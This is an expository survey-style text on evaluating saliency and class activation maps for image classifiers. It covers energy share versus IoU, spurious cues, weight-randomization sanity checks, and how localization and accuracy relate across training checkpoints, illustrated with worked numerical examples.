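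Kolesnikov and Lampert found significant distractors of this kind in only two of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, boats and trains. An annotator could miss subtler cases with so few clusters per class, but in most ImageNet classes the clusters matched different parts of the object.

### Maps that cover one part of the object

For example, a duck might fill 16 cells of a 64-cell grid, with a map that is 1 on two adjoining cells of the duck's head and 0 everywhere else. The map's energy share is 2/2, or 1.0, because none of its energy lies outside the duck. Its IoU at any threshold above zero is 2/16, or 0.125. A box drawn around the two cells falls well below the usual passing IoU of 0.5, although all the evidence in the map is on the object.

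Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, explain why CAM produces maps like this. Write $F_u$ for the vector of activations at cell $u$ and $w_c$ for the vector of weights of class $c$. The value of the map at that cell is their dot product, which factors into lengths and an angle:

$$M_c(u)=w_c\cdot F_u=\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert F_u\rVert\cos\theta_u.$$

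The length of $w_c$ is the same for every cell, so cells differ only in how strongly their features respond, $\lVert F_u\rVert$, and how well the pattern of those features matches the class weights, $\cos\theta_u$. Kim and colleagues show example images in which a bird's wings produce a strong response but a poor match, so the wings fade from the map. They trace this to the training objective, which pushes only the average of $F_u$ over all cells to line up with the class weights and does not require the features at each cell of the object to do so.

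A network might have two features and class weights $(1,0)$, with feature vectors $(5,0)$ at the head and $(1.4,4.8)$ at the wing. Both vectors have length 5, so the network responds equally strongly at both. Their cosines with the class weights are 1 and 0.28, so the map shows 5 at the head and 1.4 at the wing. Thresholding the map at half its maximum removes the wing. If the second feature represents feathers, leaving out the wing makes sense for a bird species classifier, since every bird has feathers.

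The evidence for this account in ordinary classifiers consists mainly of example images and a histogram in which the cosines inside the annotated boxes cluster at small positive values. Kim and colleagues also added a training term that improved the match wherever the features responded strongly, which raised the share of well-placed boxes on CUB from 60.74% to 76.10%. This supports the idea that poor matches limit the map, but it doesn't show that the original classifier was using the wings, because the added term changes the classifier. In the original, a wing with a strong response and a poor match contributes little to the class score, so the narrow map may describe the classifier correctly.

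Which parts of an object are distinctive depends on the other classes in the training set. Pokkalla, Sekhri and colleagues (2017), in *Class Correlation affects Single Object Localization using Pre-trained ConvNets*, studied AlexNet after training on ImageNet, which has separate classes for many kinds of dog. Their search blacked out or cropped regions of an image, kept those that mattered most to the predicted class, and repeated this on smaller and smaller regions. On 1,900 PASCAL images, the average overlap with the annotated box fell after the third step, as the search narrowed to details inside the object. The search did not use CAM, so the narrowing is not just a product of CAM's formula.

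Pokkalla and colleagues attribute the narrowing to similar training classes, because telling one kind of dog from another requires attention to small features. The search settled early for sofas and dining tables, which by their account had no similar classes in the training set, and late for aeroplanes and horses. This pattern fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because they compared existing classes, which differ in many ways, and did not retrain the network with fewer similar ones. The search was also slow for potted plants, which they attribute to details such as leaves that other classes share.

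Choe and colleagues offer a similar conjecture about CUB, where most of the randomly configured classifiers scored below a blob at the centre of the image. They suggest that because every image in CUB shows a bird, a classifier can concentrate on the parts that distinguish the species. If they are right, a classifier can rely only on the bird and still score worse than a map that does not depend on the image.

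### Reading energy share beside IoU

IoU falls when a map leaves out part of the object and when it includes background. Energy share falls only when some of the map's total lies outside the object. Comparing the two can help distinguish a narrow map from one that has spread onto the context. The table shows four maps on the same 64-cell grid, with a threshold of 0.5. Cells listed without a value are 1, and unlisted cells are 0.

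| Cells in the map | Energy share | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 duck | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 2 duck, 14 water | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| 16 duck, 16 water | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 duck, 47 water at 0.4 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The first two maps have similarly low IoU but very different energy shares. The last map has a perfect IoU even though more than half of its total lies on water, because no single water cell passes the threshold.

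Energy share and IoU can also diverge in real networks. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with an added penalty on the location of their maps in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Penalizing a low energy share produced sparse maps concentrated on the object, while penalizing any mismatch with the annotated box produced smoother maps that filled the box and had the best IoU. With boxes on only 25 training images, energy share rose by up to 23.0 points and IoU by up to 1.4.

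A high energy share with a low IoU is good evidence that the map is narrow and on the object only if the annotation follows the object's outline. If the annotation is a box, water inside it counts as duck, as in the pointing game, so a map that highlights only two cells of that water also gets an energy share of 1.0 and an IoU of 0.125. Rao and colleagues checked for this on the PASCAL images that had outlines by measuring how much of the energy inside each box was on the object.

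A small object can produce low scores even when the map is as precise as the grid allows. If a distant duck fills a quarter of one grid cell and the map is entirely on that cell, energy share and IoU are both 0.25, which looks like reliance on context. Averages can also mislead. If half the maps in a dataset cover two duck cells and the other half cover only water, the mean energy share is 0.5 and the mean IoU is 0.06, but no map has either score. It is better to compare the scores image by image and to group the images by object size.

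A low energy share can also come from an accurate map. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) notes that object detectors, networks trained to draw boxes, may use regions outside the box, so a map that shows this accurately scores lower.

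## Why a high score need not mean reliance on the object

A score map can fall entirely on the object even when the classifier depends mostly on something else. A better map would reveal some of these cases, and a more detailed annotation would reveal others. Detecting the rest requires an intervention, which means changing one part of the image while holding everything else fixed.

### Background evidence in an object cell

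Each cell of a class activation map depends on a much wider area of the image than the patch beneath it. With 3 by 3 filters, a unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, a unit in the second covers 5, and each further layer adds 2. Each time the network halves its grid, the amount that later layers add doubles. Four halvings turn an image 224 pixels wide into a 14 by 14 grid, after which each 3 by 3 layer adds 32 pixels, twice the width of a cell. A transformer represents each patch of the image by a vector called a token, and its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average over all tokens. After just one layer, the token for a patch showing a duck can carry information from anywhere in the image.

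Suppose a network has a single active cell, which sits over the duck, and that the activation of this cell is also the score for "duck":

$$h = 0.2\,o + 0.8\,b.$$

Here $o$ is the evidence from the duck and $b$ the evidence from the background, and both equal 1 in the photograph.

| Image | Score for "duck" |
|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 |
| Duck removed | 0.8 |
| Background removed | 0.2 |

The map is 1 over the duck and 0 elsewhere, so its energy share is 100% and it counts as a hit in the pointing game. Yet the background contributes four times as much to the classifier's score as the duck does. The energy share would be the same for any other pair of weights, even 0 for the duck and 1 for the background.

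The map is arithmetically correct, since the active cell does contribute the whole score. HiResCAM, whose guarantee also concerns cells, would produce the same map. Outlining the duck more carefully would not help either. Tracing the map back to the input would help, because multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.2 for the duck and 0.8 for the background, which are the correct values for a linear network.

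Tracing works well when the mixing is simple. The video networks in *READ* run a small convolution over neighbouring tokens before their main computation. Only 32% of the convolution's weight falls on a token's own position, averaged over the 24 blocks of one network. The mapping method therefore assigns each block's credit back to the neighbouring tokens in proportion to these weights. This gave more faithful maps than shifting the credit by one patch on all three video collections tested. The correction is possible because the convolution's weights are the same for every clip. By contrast, attention weights differ from image to image, and in a deep network the mixing passes through many nonlinear steps.

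Pixel-level maps can also highlight places that carry no information about the label. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with random noise. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its gradient maps were not zero in the noisy corner. They conclude that such maps can be untruthful, and suggest that networks carry irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. The conclusion goes a little too far, since a network may be sensitive to a patch that cannot help it predict the label. Changing the patch and watching the output would show whether it is. In the mixing cell, too, removing the duck and the background in turn reveals the weights without any map.

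### Spurious cues inside the outline

A map can be accurate to the pixel and still mislead if the annotated region contains more than the object. Singla and Feizi documented many possible cases of this in ImageNet. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate distortions, because single units in such networks tend to respond to patterns people can recognize. For each of 232 classes, they multiplied the average activation of every unit in the second-to-last layer by its weight for the class, and kept the five units with the highest products.

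This gave 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated the unit most strongly, at heat maps of where it responded, and at versions of the images altered to amplify the pattern. The feature counted as core if most workers judged the pattern to be part of the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background. The workers found 160 spurious features, spread over 93 classes.

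Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training images of the class in which the unit responded most strongly. They used its activation map as a soft mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise $z$ where the mask was high:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\,(z\odot m), \qquad \sigma = 0.25.$$

The table shows how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost for the five foreground spurious features they list as examples. The last column converts each drop into a number of images. A jacamar is a tropical bird.

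| Class | Accuracy on the class (%) | Drop (points) | Images out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 71.1 | 46.2 | 30 |
| Plate | 64.5 | 32.3 | 21 |
| Potter's wheel | 95.6 | 21.5 | 14 |
| Jacamar | 97.0 | 21.5 | 14 |
| Desk | 69.8 | 7.7 | 5 |

"Foreground" does not mean inside the object's box. Singla and Feizi did not compare the masks with boxes, and they do not name the cue for any of these five features, so we cannot determine from the drops alone which cues a box would include. However, another spurious feature for plates responds to food, and noise on it lowered accuracy by 36.9 points. Food on a plate lies inside any box drawn around the plate. The feature listed for woks is also spurious for soup bowls, where noise on it also lowered accuracy by 46.2 points. This suggests that it responds to the contents of the dish, though that is a guess. The positions of the cues for the desk, the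 jacamar and the potter's wheel are unknown.

For example, suppose a classifier recognizes plates by the food on them. The box around the plate covers 4 by 4 cells, the food fills 3 by 3 of them, and the map marks exactly the food. The energy share is 100% and the highest point is a hit. The IoU is 9/16, or 0.56, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the predicted box counts as correct. The map does well on all three measures even though the classifier relies on the food.

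If the annotator traced the visible plate and left out the food, the energy share would drop to zero and expose the problem. Other cues are harder to separate. In their instructions to the workers, Singla and Feizi mention graffiti on a freight car, which an annotator would have to mark as a separate region because it lies on the car's surface. They also show a feature whose heat map covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Only the amplified images, in which the wires became stronger, showed that the feature responded to the wires. A cue such as a person's gender has no region of its own, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss such cues. To find out whether a classifier relies on one, a researcher has to change the cue itself or compare pictures that differ in little else.

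The accuracy drops show that the classifier used these cues, but they are weaker evidence that it used them more than the object. They come from the 65 images in which each cue was most prominent, and noise on a cue that overlaps the object also falls partly on the object. A larger mask also adds more total noise at the same $\sigma$. For the jacamar, noise on the spurious region lowered accuracy by 21.5 points and noise on a core region did not lower it, but the spurious region received about 1.6 times as much noise in total. When Singla and Feizi raised the core noise to about the same total, accuracy fell by 38.5 points, more than it had with noise on the spurious region. After the same correction for the drake, noise on the spurious regions still lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 points, compared with at most 16.9 for the core regions. The drake is therefore a much stronger example than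 the jacamar of a classifier relying more on spurious cues than on the object.

### What rescaling removes

Under the usual normalization, multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change its localization score, so the score contains no information about how much evidence the map represents.

A network might compute its score for "duck" as a constant 0.5 plus the average of the map over 16 cells. In one photograph, the duck's cell holds 6 and every other cell holds 0. In another, the duck's cell holds 0.06 and the rest again hold 0. After normalization the two maps are identical, and both have an energy share of 100%. Removing the duck lowers the score from 0.875 to 0.5 in the first photograph, but only from 0.504 to 0.5 in the second. If "goose" scores 0.3 in both, the network classifies the second photograph as "duck" almost entirely because of the constant, and would still do so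 if the duck were removed.

The masks in Singla and Feizi's experiment have the same property. Each mask is an activation map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the noise reaches full strength at the map's peak even if the unit barely responded. Choosing the images with the highest activations reduces the problem, because few of those responses are likely to be weak.

Grad-CAM discards scale and also sets negative values to zero. Suppose the duck adds 2 to the score and the water subtracts 1.5. The map shows only the duck, although removing the water would raise the score from 0.5 to 2. By the definition of reliance as a change in output, this classifier relies heavily on context, which here counts against the label.

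Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose Dual-Polarity Precision, a score that keeps the sign of the evidence. It measures the share of positive evidence that lies inside the object's mask and the share of negative evidence that lies outside it. The duck and water example would score perfectly on both measures. The score is reasonable if the aim is a map that separates the object from its surroundings, but it rewards a form of dependence on the background.

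Researchers can expose these problems with almost no extra work by keeping the map's raw values, including their signs, and reporting them beside the class score and the map for the runner-up class. More detailed annotation would not help, because it would not show how much each location contributes to the class score.

### Context that decides whether the object counts

So far, object and background have each added something to the score. A network can also combine them so that the duck counts as evidence only when there is water around it. Let $o$ and $c$ be 1 when the duck and the water are present and 0 when they are absent. An ordinary unit computes such a combination if it adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero:

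$$f(o,c)=\mathrm{ReLU}(o+c-1).$$

For these inputs the result equals the product $o\times c$. Compare a network that multiplies the two with one that averages them:

| Network | Intact | Duck removed | Water removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o\times c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(o+c)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A map that multiplies each input by its gradient gives the duck and the water equal values in both networks, so after normalization the two maps are the same. A map that treats the water as a fixed multiplier gives the duck all the credit in the first network, for an energy share of 100%. Neither map shows that the duck is worthless to the first network on dry land. The quantity that does show it compares all four versions of the image:

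$$I=f(1,1)-f(0,1)-f(1,0)+f(0,0).$$

Suppose a classifier's score depends on a duck and the water around it, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The interaction between them is 1 if the score is their product and 0 if it is their average. A grid with one number per location cannot record this interaction, so neither a sharper map of separate contributions nor a better annotation can reveal it. Measuring it requires removing the duck twice, once with the water present and once without, and comparing the changes in the score.

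Real networks contain multipliers of this kind. The networks in *READ* scale their internal signals by a gate, a set of numbers that each block computes from the video. In one experiment, the researchers ran one clip through the network with the gate values frozen from a second clip. The network predicted the second clip's class in 88% of pairs from one collection and 92% from another, with 40 pairs in each. When the researchers instead froze the parts that carry information along the video, this happened in at most 2% of pairs.

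Their map treats the gate as a fixed scaling, and they count the result in the map's favour because it at least retains the component that decides the class. But a map that holds the gate fixed does not show which part of the video set the gate's value. It may have been the object or the background, and the experiment did not separate the two.

Normalization inside a network creates a milder version of the same problem. The final score in these networks depends on the direction of an internal vector and not on its length. Leaving out constant factors, suppose the score is the first coordinate divided by the length, and that the object contributes $(3,0)$ and the context $(0,4)$. The sum is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the score is 0.6. A map that looks only at the first coordinate gives the context nothing, yet removing the context raises the score to 1. A better map does help here. If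 it uses the gradient of the score after the division, it gives the context −0.38, close to the true effect of −0.4. *READ* used a correction of this general kind, averaged along the path through each block, and it made the maps more faithful to the spatial evidence on both collections where the paper compared maps with and without it. The correction is lost if a later step sets negative values to zero.

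A classifier's answer can depend on something missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. Their Grad-CAM map for one such mistake fell mainly on the sheep. This map would look like a success if scored against a box around the animal, but the network had learned to look for the square, which the map could not mark because it was absent.

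Bacha and George found the square by searching the training data. They compared the direction in which each training image would change the network's weights with the direction for the misclassified test image. The most influential images showed sheep with the square, and a gradient map on those images marked the square. The more training images contained the square, the less accurate the network became on sheep without it. The Grad-CAM comparison uses a single picture, but the reason Grad-CAM failed applies to any map that covers only the test image. Someone who already suspected the shortcut could expose it directly by adding the square to a test image.

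### Maps that barely depend on the network

Objects in photographs tend to have sharp edges and stand out from their surroundings, so a map can highlight them without reflecting anything the network has learned. An edge detector would produce such a map without a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and comparing the new map with the old. For a linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights must change the map. The researchers randomized whole networks at once, layer after layer in a cascade, and one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. In a companion test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

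Wang and colleagues recount that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data, even though both methods did well on other measures. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values during backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Kim, Seo and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. If so, its maps follow the visible shapes, including the outline of any object, regardless of what the classifier does.

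*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of this test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, since it highlighted the object that mattered and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because there is only one thing to highlight. Guided backpropagation therefore reflects at least some of what a network has learned, but this finding is less reassuring for localization benchmarks, where many pictures contain just one prominent object. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

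The outcome also depends on the similarity measure. Consider two maps with three cells each, $(10,9,8)$ and $(8,9,10)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although they rank the cells in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real example from a transformer with a built-in map. After randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but their rankings were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. The ranking matters more for localization because the pointing game and PxAP depend on the order of the cells, and by that standard the map passes.

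In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP did badly even when its maps were compared by rank. After its developers randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after was about 1.00. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the map may still have reflected something the network had learned. But the last layers determine which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot show what supported the prediction.

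A map that partly fails the test can still earn a respectable localization score. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) studied plant disease classifiers with Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. With both methods, between 70% and 78% of the map's total value fell on the leaf, compared with 60% expected by chance. Yet the SmoothGrad maps depended substantially on the structure of the image rather than on the trained classifier. Conversely, Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 networks and found that pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights without consistently raising their localization scores.

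Image annotations cannot expose a map of this kind, because the map may match the object very well. The test changes the network's weights, not the picture, and the remedy is a different mapping method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing is necessary but not sufficient. The network whose only active cell sat over the duck could pass easily, since random weights would probably activate other cells and change the map. Its original map would still show all the evidence on the duck, even though four fifths of the score came from the background.

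## Localization and accuracy over the course of training

A classifier starts with random weights or weights from a previously trained network, and training adjusts them over many passes through the images, called epochs. A checkpoint is the saved state of the network at one point in training. Researchers can measure accuracy and localization at every checkpoint. If the two rise together, that is weak evidence that the classifier becomes accurate by learning to use the object. In some published experiments, localization falls while accuracy is still rising.

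### Checkpoints, models and images

The claim that localization correlates with accuracy can mean that a network localizes better at the checkpoints where it classifies better. It can also mean that more accurate networks localize better, or that a network localizes better on the images it classifies correctly. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

One set of published figures allows an estimate across images. Shaharabany and Wolf (2021), in *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization*, freeze a trained classifier $f$ and train a second network $g$ to draw the map. The map multiplies the image $I$ pixel by pixel, and $g$ learns to keep the classifier's output the same while making the map as small as it can:

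$$\min_g\; D\big(f(I),\,f(I\odot g(I))\big)+\lambda\,\lVert g(I)\rVert_1,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. On CUB, 79.56% of the test images got the right label, 82.85% got a well-placed box, and 67.00% got both. If labels and boxes had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be 0.7956 × 0.8285, or 65.9%. The excess is about one point. Put differently, the box was good in 84% of the correctly labelled images and in 78% of the mislabelled ones, which is a correlation of 0.07 (assuming that all three figures describe the same pair of networks). Even this small association need not mean that finding the bird helped the classifier, since a bird half hidden by leaves is harder both to name and to box.

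The same calculation fails on the CUB tables that Choe and colleagues published in 2020. Top-1 localization can never exceed accuracy, but for CAM on VGG they report a top-1 localization of 45.8 and an accuracy of 26.8. Top-1 localization exceeds accuracy for five of their 18 CUB models, so the two sets of figures must come from different checkpoints.

### Two curves that share a trend

Almost any two measures that improve during training will correlate with each other. In the made-up run below, localization and accuracy both rise by a steady amount per epoch, apart from small deviations.

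| Epoch | Accuracy | Localization | Accuracy minus its trend | Localization minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 51 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 42 | 51 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 50 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 61 | −2 | +2 |
| 5 | 71 | 61 | +1 | −1 |

The correlation between accuracy and localization is 0.91. Subtracting a linear trend from each series changes it to −1, meaning that whenever the network classified better than its trend, it localized worse than its trend. The 0.91 therefore reflects only that both scores trended in the same direction from epoch 1 to epoch 5. More training changed the network's features, which affected both scores, possibly through separate mechanisms.

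Subtracting a line works here because the trends are straight. Real learning curves are steep at first and then flatten, so subtracting a line doesn't remove all of the shared trend. A cut in the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, can also shift accuracy and localization in the same epoch, and subtracting a smooth trend would not remove that jump. Choe and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth of its value every 15 epochs on CUB and every 3 epochs on their other datasets.

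Comparing several runs at the same epoch avoids both problems. Suppose someone trains 20 copies of a network from different random starting points. If the copies that are more accurate at epoch 10 also localize better at that epoch, the length of training cannot explain the correlation, because all 20 have trained equally long. The correlation still would not show what the copies rely on to classify images.

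### Early peaks

Choe and colleagues plotted learning curves for six methods on three network designs (VGG, Inception and ResNet50) and three datasets, training for 50 epochs on CUB and 10 on ImageNet and OpenImages. In most cases localization scores rose during training. In some, such as SPG on CUB and CAM on OpenImages, they were best near the start. SPG trains the network partly on rough object masks made from its own activations. Choe and colleagues write that in these cases training for classification "rather hurts localization performance", and they leave the reason to future work.

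All these networks had already been fully trained on ImageNet before the first plotted epoch. The CUB curves therefore start with features that can already detect birds, and they show how localization changes as those features adapt to telling species apart. This makes an early peak less surprising, because a network may highlight most of the bird before it narrows to the distinctive parts. The ImageNet curves provide little evidence about how localization first develops, because the networks had already learned the same dataset.

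An early peak can also be measurement noise. After their paper was accepted, Choe and colleagues added a warning that localization fluctuates a lot in early epochs, "so the peak performance is noise rather than the real performance". The highest of several noisy scores is biased upwards. For example, if ten checkpoints localize equally well and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be 3.1 points too high on average.

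Their original comparison used the checkpoint that localized best on a set of held-out images with boxes or masks. They now recommend the final checkpoint, and the journal version uses it throughout. Their OpenImages results give some support to this change. CAM's selected checkpoints averaged 59.1 on pixel average precision, while its final checkpoints, trained with the same settings, averaged 60.0. Selecting the checkpoint with the best held-out localization did not improve the test score, even though this was one of the cases in which localization seemed to peak early.

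Noise is a poorer explanation for the results on CUB, where Murtaza and colleagues later tracked CAM. Localization on their validation images rose during the first few epochs, then declined and settled at a lower level, while accuracy kept rising and peaked towards the end of training. A random fluctuation could explain a brief peak, but not a lasting decline. They also repeated the selection in 300 experiments with deliberately distorted boxes, and the selected epochs tended to be nearly the same as with the true boxes. Annotation errors are therefore an unlikely cause of the peak. Chance in the training itself could still be the cause, because the true and distorted boxes were used to evaluate the same networks on the same images.

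A map's localization can also decline when the classifier has not changed. In Shaharabany and Wolf's method, only the map-drawing network trains. After one epoch its map roughly covers the bird, after a few more it follows the outline well, and later it shrinks to the parts that matter most to the classifier. The classifier's weights are frozen, so its accuracy and its reliance on each part of the image stay the same throughout. Shaharabany and Wolf stop training at the epoch in which the predicted box contains the largest share of the map's total value. This rule requires no annotated boxes. It works because once the map breaks into separate pieces, a box around the largest piece leaves some of the total outside.

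CAM has no separate network to train, so a change in its maps over time comes from a change in the classifier's features or final weights. In the frozen case, though, the late maps localize worst even though they arguably describe the classifier most accurately, since they leave out more of what the classifier doesn't need. A fall in IoU late in training therefore doesn't by itself indicate that something has gone wrong with the classifier.

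### Similar localization, very different accuracy

The conference version of Choe and colleagues' paper reports each model's accuracy and MaxBoxAcc on CUB. HaS hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL erases the regions that one part of the network has found so that another part must use other regions.

| Method | VGG accuracy | VGG MaxBoxAcc | Inception accuracy | Inception MaxBoxAcc | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 MaxBoxAcc |
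|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 26.8 | 71.1 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 73.2 |
| HaS | 70.9 | 76.2 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 74.5 | 78.1 |
| ACoL | 56.1 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 72.7 |
| SPG | 63.1 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 37.8 | 71.4 |
| ADL | 31.1 | 75.6 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 32.7 | 73.5 |
| CutMix | 29.2 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 55.9 | 67.8 |

With ResNet50, CAM and ADL localize about equally well, at 73.2 and 73.5, but CAM classifies the species correctly in 58.4% of images and ADL in only 32.7%. A network can evidently learn to locate a bird long before it learns to identify the species. Highlighting the bird may be enough to produce a good box, while identifying one of 200 species requires finer distinctions.

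Over all 18 models, the correlation between accuracy and localization is −0.31, but this comes almost entirely from differences between the network designs. The Inception models have the highest average accuracy (63.0, against 46.2 for VGG and 53.9 for ResNet50) and by far the lowest average localization (61.8, against 71.8 and 72.8). After subtracting each design's own averages, the correlation is −0.02, so there is little evidence that better classifiers of the same design localize worse.

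The correlations within single designs are −0.16 for VGG, −0.37 for Inception and +0.41 for ResNet50, but each comes from only six models, too few to be reliable. Removing HaS, which has both the highest accuracy and the highest localization among the ResNet50 models, changes the ResNet50 correlation from +0.41 to −0.19.

Choe and colleagues also chose these checkpoints and their settings by how well the models localized objects in held-out images. This favours models that localize well, whatever their accuracy, and it often picked checkpoints from early epochs, before the classifier had finished learning. The table therefore shows that good localization can coexist with poor accuracy, but not how the two are related among networks that people have trained to classify well and would use.

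The journal version by Choe and colleagues comes closer because it reports final checkpoints. It also gives usable ImageNet accuracies. In the conference version, the ImageNet accuracies for the five later methods are almost identical to their localization scores, apparently because of a copying error. The table shows the correlations over the same six methods and three designs, calculated from the published tables. Those in the last column are calculated after removing the differences between designs.

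| Dataset | Localization metric | All 18 models | VGG | Inception | ResNet50 | Designs' averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | mPxAP | −0.51 | −0.76 | −0.45 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| OpenImages | mPxAP | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.57 | −0.11 |
| ImageNet | MaxBoxAccV2 | +0.70 | +0.92 | +0.90 | +0.17 | +0.71 |

When models are compared only with others of the same design, the negative relationship holds for every design on CUB but mostly disappears on OpenImages. On ImageNet, the more accurate models localize better. Choe and colleagues' figures suggest that the sign of the correlation between classification and localization performance depends on the dataset. This fits the figures better than their conclusion that the two "do not correlate", though that conclusion is a fair warning against using one in place of the other.

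One possible reason is that narrowing to distinctive parts helps a classifier more on CUB than on ImageNet, where most classes differ in their overall shape. These figures aren't enough to confirm this, because the metrics also differ, with masks for CUB and boxes for ImageNet, and the models' settings were still chosen for localization. The ImageNet correlation also drops from 0.70 to 0.32 when it includes GC-Net, a seventh method that Choe and colleagues tested there. GC-Net predicts a simple shape, such as a rectangle or an ellipse, instead of a score map. It classifies about as well as CAM but localizes much worse.

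Results that different groups reported for their own methods on CUB show no clear relationship either. Shaharabany and Wolf list accuracy and localization for nine earlier methods. CAM has the highest accuracy of the nine, 80.65%, and the lowest localization, 56.00%. PsyNet has the lowest accuracy, 69.67%, and localizes at 80.32%. The correlation across the nine is about −0.2, though the methods differ in network design and training. On a collection of car photographs, CAM and ADL both have 88.9% accuracy but localize at 65.2% and 82.8%. If these scores measured reliance, the ADL classifier would use the car much more than the CAM classifier without being more accurate.

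### Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy

People who have only image labels will normally keep the checkpoint that classifies best. Murtaza and colleagues found that, for CAM on CUB, the model with the best validation accuracy had a localization score (MaxBoxAcc) of 29.37 on the test images, while the model chosen with true boxes had 70.40. On ImageNet, the scores were 46.83 and 64.06.

The table can't separate the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of the threshold, so the 41-point difference on CUB doesn't show that the more accurate checkpoint had a much worse map. The accuracy-selected models also appear to have had their thresholds set by Otsu's method, which uses only the map itself and splits its values into two groups that vary as little as possible internally. The models chosen with boxes had the best threshold for the test set. As the earlier Selective Search example showed,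 a bad threshold alone can lower CAM's score by about as much.

Other entries in the same table keep the threshold rule fixed and vary how the model was selected. With the threshold set using the test boxes, CAM scored 70.40 on CUB when the model was selected using true boxes and 61.20 when it was selected using rough Selective Search boxes. ADL's score fell from 75.83 to 32.08. The change in model selection alone therefore lowered CAM's score by about 9 points and ADL's by about 44. These drops don't isolate the effect of stopping training too early or too late, because model selection covered the learning rate and other settings as well as the epoch.

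Murtaza and colleagues recommend using automatically generated boxes to choose the checkpoint. With boxes from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the internet, CAM scored 69.76 on CUB, almost as high as with true boxes. This is good advice for getting boxes, but someone who wants to know what a classifier relies on should examine the checkpoint that people will use, even if an earlier one has a better map. The earlier checkpoint is a different classifier, and on CUB it is often much less accurate.

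### What the prediction needs, epoch by epoch

Zhao, Chen and Xu (2026), in *FocaLogic*, follow training with a measure that does not use a score map. A segmentation program first divides each image into regions. The method then removes one region at a time and continues with every version of the image that still gets the classifier's original answer, until no further region can go. What remains is a collection $V$ of small sets of regions, each of which is enough to preserve the answer. With $T$ for the object's regions, two scores compare these sets with the object:

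$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\mathrm{area}(v\cap T)}{\mathrm{area}(v)},\qquad
\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\mathrm{area}(v\cap T)}{\mathrm{area}(T)}.$$

Focus precision, $\mathcal{P}$, is the fraction of the kept area (the part of the picture the classifier needs) that lies on the object. Focus recall, $\mathcal{R}$, is the fraction of the object that lies in the kept area. If the kept area is the whole picture and a duck fills a fifth of it, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. If the kept area is the same size as the duck and covers four fifths of it, both scores are 0.8.

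These scores come closer to reliance than a localization score does, because they depend on how the classifier responds to altered images. But focus precision describes what is sufficient for the answer, while reliance describes what would be lost if part of the image were removed. Suppose the duck alone is enough for the answer "duck", and so is the water alone. The method finds two sets, one with each. If duck and water have the same area, precision and recall are both 0.5. But removing either one and leaving the other changes no answers, so the reliance on each, measured by the number of correct answers lost, is zero.

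Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on ImageNet from random weights for 50 epochs. The kept regions gradually concentrated on the object, and recall was high from the early epochs on. They attribute the high recall to the network spreading its focus over the whole image at first and later dropping unneeded regions. If they are right, training removes background from the evidence the network uses, as one would hope.

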